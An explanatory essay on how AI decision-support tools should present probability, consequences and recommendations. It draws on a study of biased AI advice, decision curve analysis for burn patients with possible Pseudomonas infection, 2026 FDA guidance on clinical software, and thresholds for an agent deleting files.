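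Hammaad Adam and colleagues compared AI descriptions with AI recommendations in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about mental health emergencies and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, the decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose to send the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

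The flag was no more accurate than the recommendation, but it let people decide for themselves how to respond to the risk. That freedom lets people reject good advice as well as bad. A hospital that trusted its program's recommendations more than its doctors' judgment might therefore prefer recommendations to flags, but it would first need evidence that the recommendations were better for its own patients.

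### Judging a model at every threshold

Hospitals can test whether a model helps patients with different stakes by using decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. They calculate a model's net benefit at a threshold t. If n patients include TP whom the doctor correctly treats and FP whom the doctor treats needlessly,

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / n.

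The fraction t / (1 − t), where t is the treatment threshold, is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the benefit of a needed one. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so nineteen needless treatments do as much harm as one needed treatment does good. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A model that doesn't beat both of these policies at a given threshold isn't worth using there.

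This example uses the three groups of 100 burn patients, in which 1, 7 and 51 patients respectively had the infection. Model L merged the first two groups and model H merged the last two. The table adds a model that shows the true probabilities of 1%, 7% and 51%, and a version that blends the danger into those probabilities with a weight of 19. The table's figures are net benefits per 100 patients.

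| Policy | Typical patients (threshold 5%) | Drug-sensitive patients (threshold 24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 15.4 | −5.7 |
| Model L | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Model H | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| True probabilities | 16.8 | 11.8 |
| Blended scores | 15.4 | 4.4 |

The blended scores are 16%, 59% and 95%. A doctor who compares them with a 5% threshold treats everyone, so the model is useless for typical patients. The model's AUROC would not show this, but a decision curve does, because the curve depends on whether the scores are the probabilities the doctor takes them to be.

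A doctor could also use the curve to choose between L and H, which are both calibrated. H is better for thresholds from 1% to 7%, and L for thresholds from 7% to 51%. Choosing by Brier score alone would give everyone L. Users still have to set their own threshold, and the curve's estimate of benefit holds only if they act whenever the predicted risk exceeds that threshold. If many doctors ignore a 10% risk, the actual benefit will be smaller than the curve shows.

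### US rules on risk scores and recommendations

In the United States, whether a program shows a risk score or a recommendation can affect whether it is regulated as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software for health professionals must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device. The third is that the software supports or provides recommendations rather than directing the professional's judgment, and the fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations.

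In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk probability or score for a specific disease as a "specific" output, which made the software a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency deleted that statement from the guidance in January 2026. The FDA still doesn't accept that software giving one answer instead of a list of options meets the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It could later withdraw this policy.

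Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on January 29, includes the agency's examples. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, much as MYCIN did. Another predicts the risk of future heart problems. The FDA would leave both alone, but it would regulate the second program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where the line falls between those two time frames. The National Law Review adds that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

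The distinction between long-term and 24-hour risk depends on how much time the user has to decide. A doctor with a week can check how a program reached "10%", but one with an hour may have to trust the program's output, whether it is a probability or advice. A program for burned patients with suspected *Pseudomonas* would probably be closer to the 24-hour example.

The FDA is considering a different scheme for devices that use generative AI and released a discussion paper on it on August 18 (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from a business lobby, describes the scheme's two axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures how likely a wrong output is, so a device could score high on both and still be very reliable. Developers would need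 to measure its error rate separately.

### When a separate probability adds little

Someone whose house is about to flood needs a red warning, not a percentage. Red covers only one box in the Met Office's grid of likelihood and impact, so people can tell from the colour alone that the flood is both severe and highly likely. Combining likelihood and impact hides neither in this case, and the Met Office is right to begin its red warnings by telling people to act.

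Alarms also have to combine probability, consequence and recommendation into one signal. If a monitor sounds when a patient's chance of cardiac arrest in the next hour reaches 5%, the nurse should go to the bed, whether the exact figure is 5% or 7%. The hospital should account for the stakes when it sets the threshold. It can choose a low one, but false alarms damage trust, which limits how low it can go. If two alarms sound at once and only one nurse is free, the nurse also needs to see the probabilities, because one patient may be at 6% and the other at 60%.

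An AI agent that acts on its own may have no human reader. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that nobody needs a file. Deleting an unneeded file saves 1 unit of storage costs, and deleting a needed one does 99 units of harm. The threshold for deleting is 99%, so the agent should keep the file or ask. If there is a backup, a mistake might do only 4 units of harm, which lowers the threshold to 80%, so the agent should delete the file. Developers can apply such thresholds in ordinary code outside the model, and the experiments on stated penalties suggest they should.

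Developers should record the agent's 97% probability that a file is unneeded, even though no one needs to see it when the agent deletes the file. If the agent has deleted 1,000 files at 97% and people needed 200 of them, its probabilities are too high. If people needed 30, the probabilities are right, and any complaint is about the threshold for deleting. Developers could not tell which to fix from a log of deletions alone.

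### A report on the burned patient

A program that keeps the three parts separate could give the doctor the following report. The second column is for the typical patient. The third is for the drug-sensitive patient, for whom a needless course does 6 units of harm instead of 1. No test is available for either patient.

| | Typical patient | Drug-sensitive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 10% for *Pseudomonas* infection. Of 100 earlier patients rated at 10%, ten had it. | The same |
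| Consequences | Missing the infection could be fatal, and is about 19 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. | Missing the infection could be fatal, but is only about 3 times as bad as a needless course. |
| Recommendation | Treat now, because treatment is worthwhile above 5%. Look for other causes too, since infection is unlikely. | Hold off and keep watching, because treatment is worthwhile only above 24%. Look for other causes. |

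A doctor in a hurry can read only the last row. One who disagrees with the recommendation can see whether she disputes the probability or the threshold. If she has just seen a skin lesion typical of *Pseudomonas*, she should raise the probability, and both patients may need treatment. If the second patient tolerates the drug normally after all, the probability stays at 10%, the threshold falls to 5%, and the recommendation changes to treatment.
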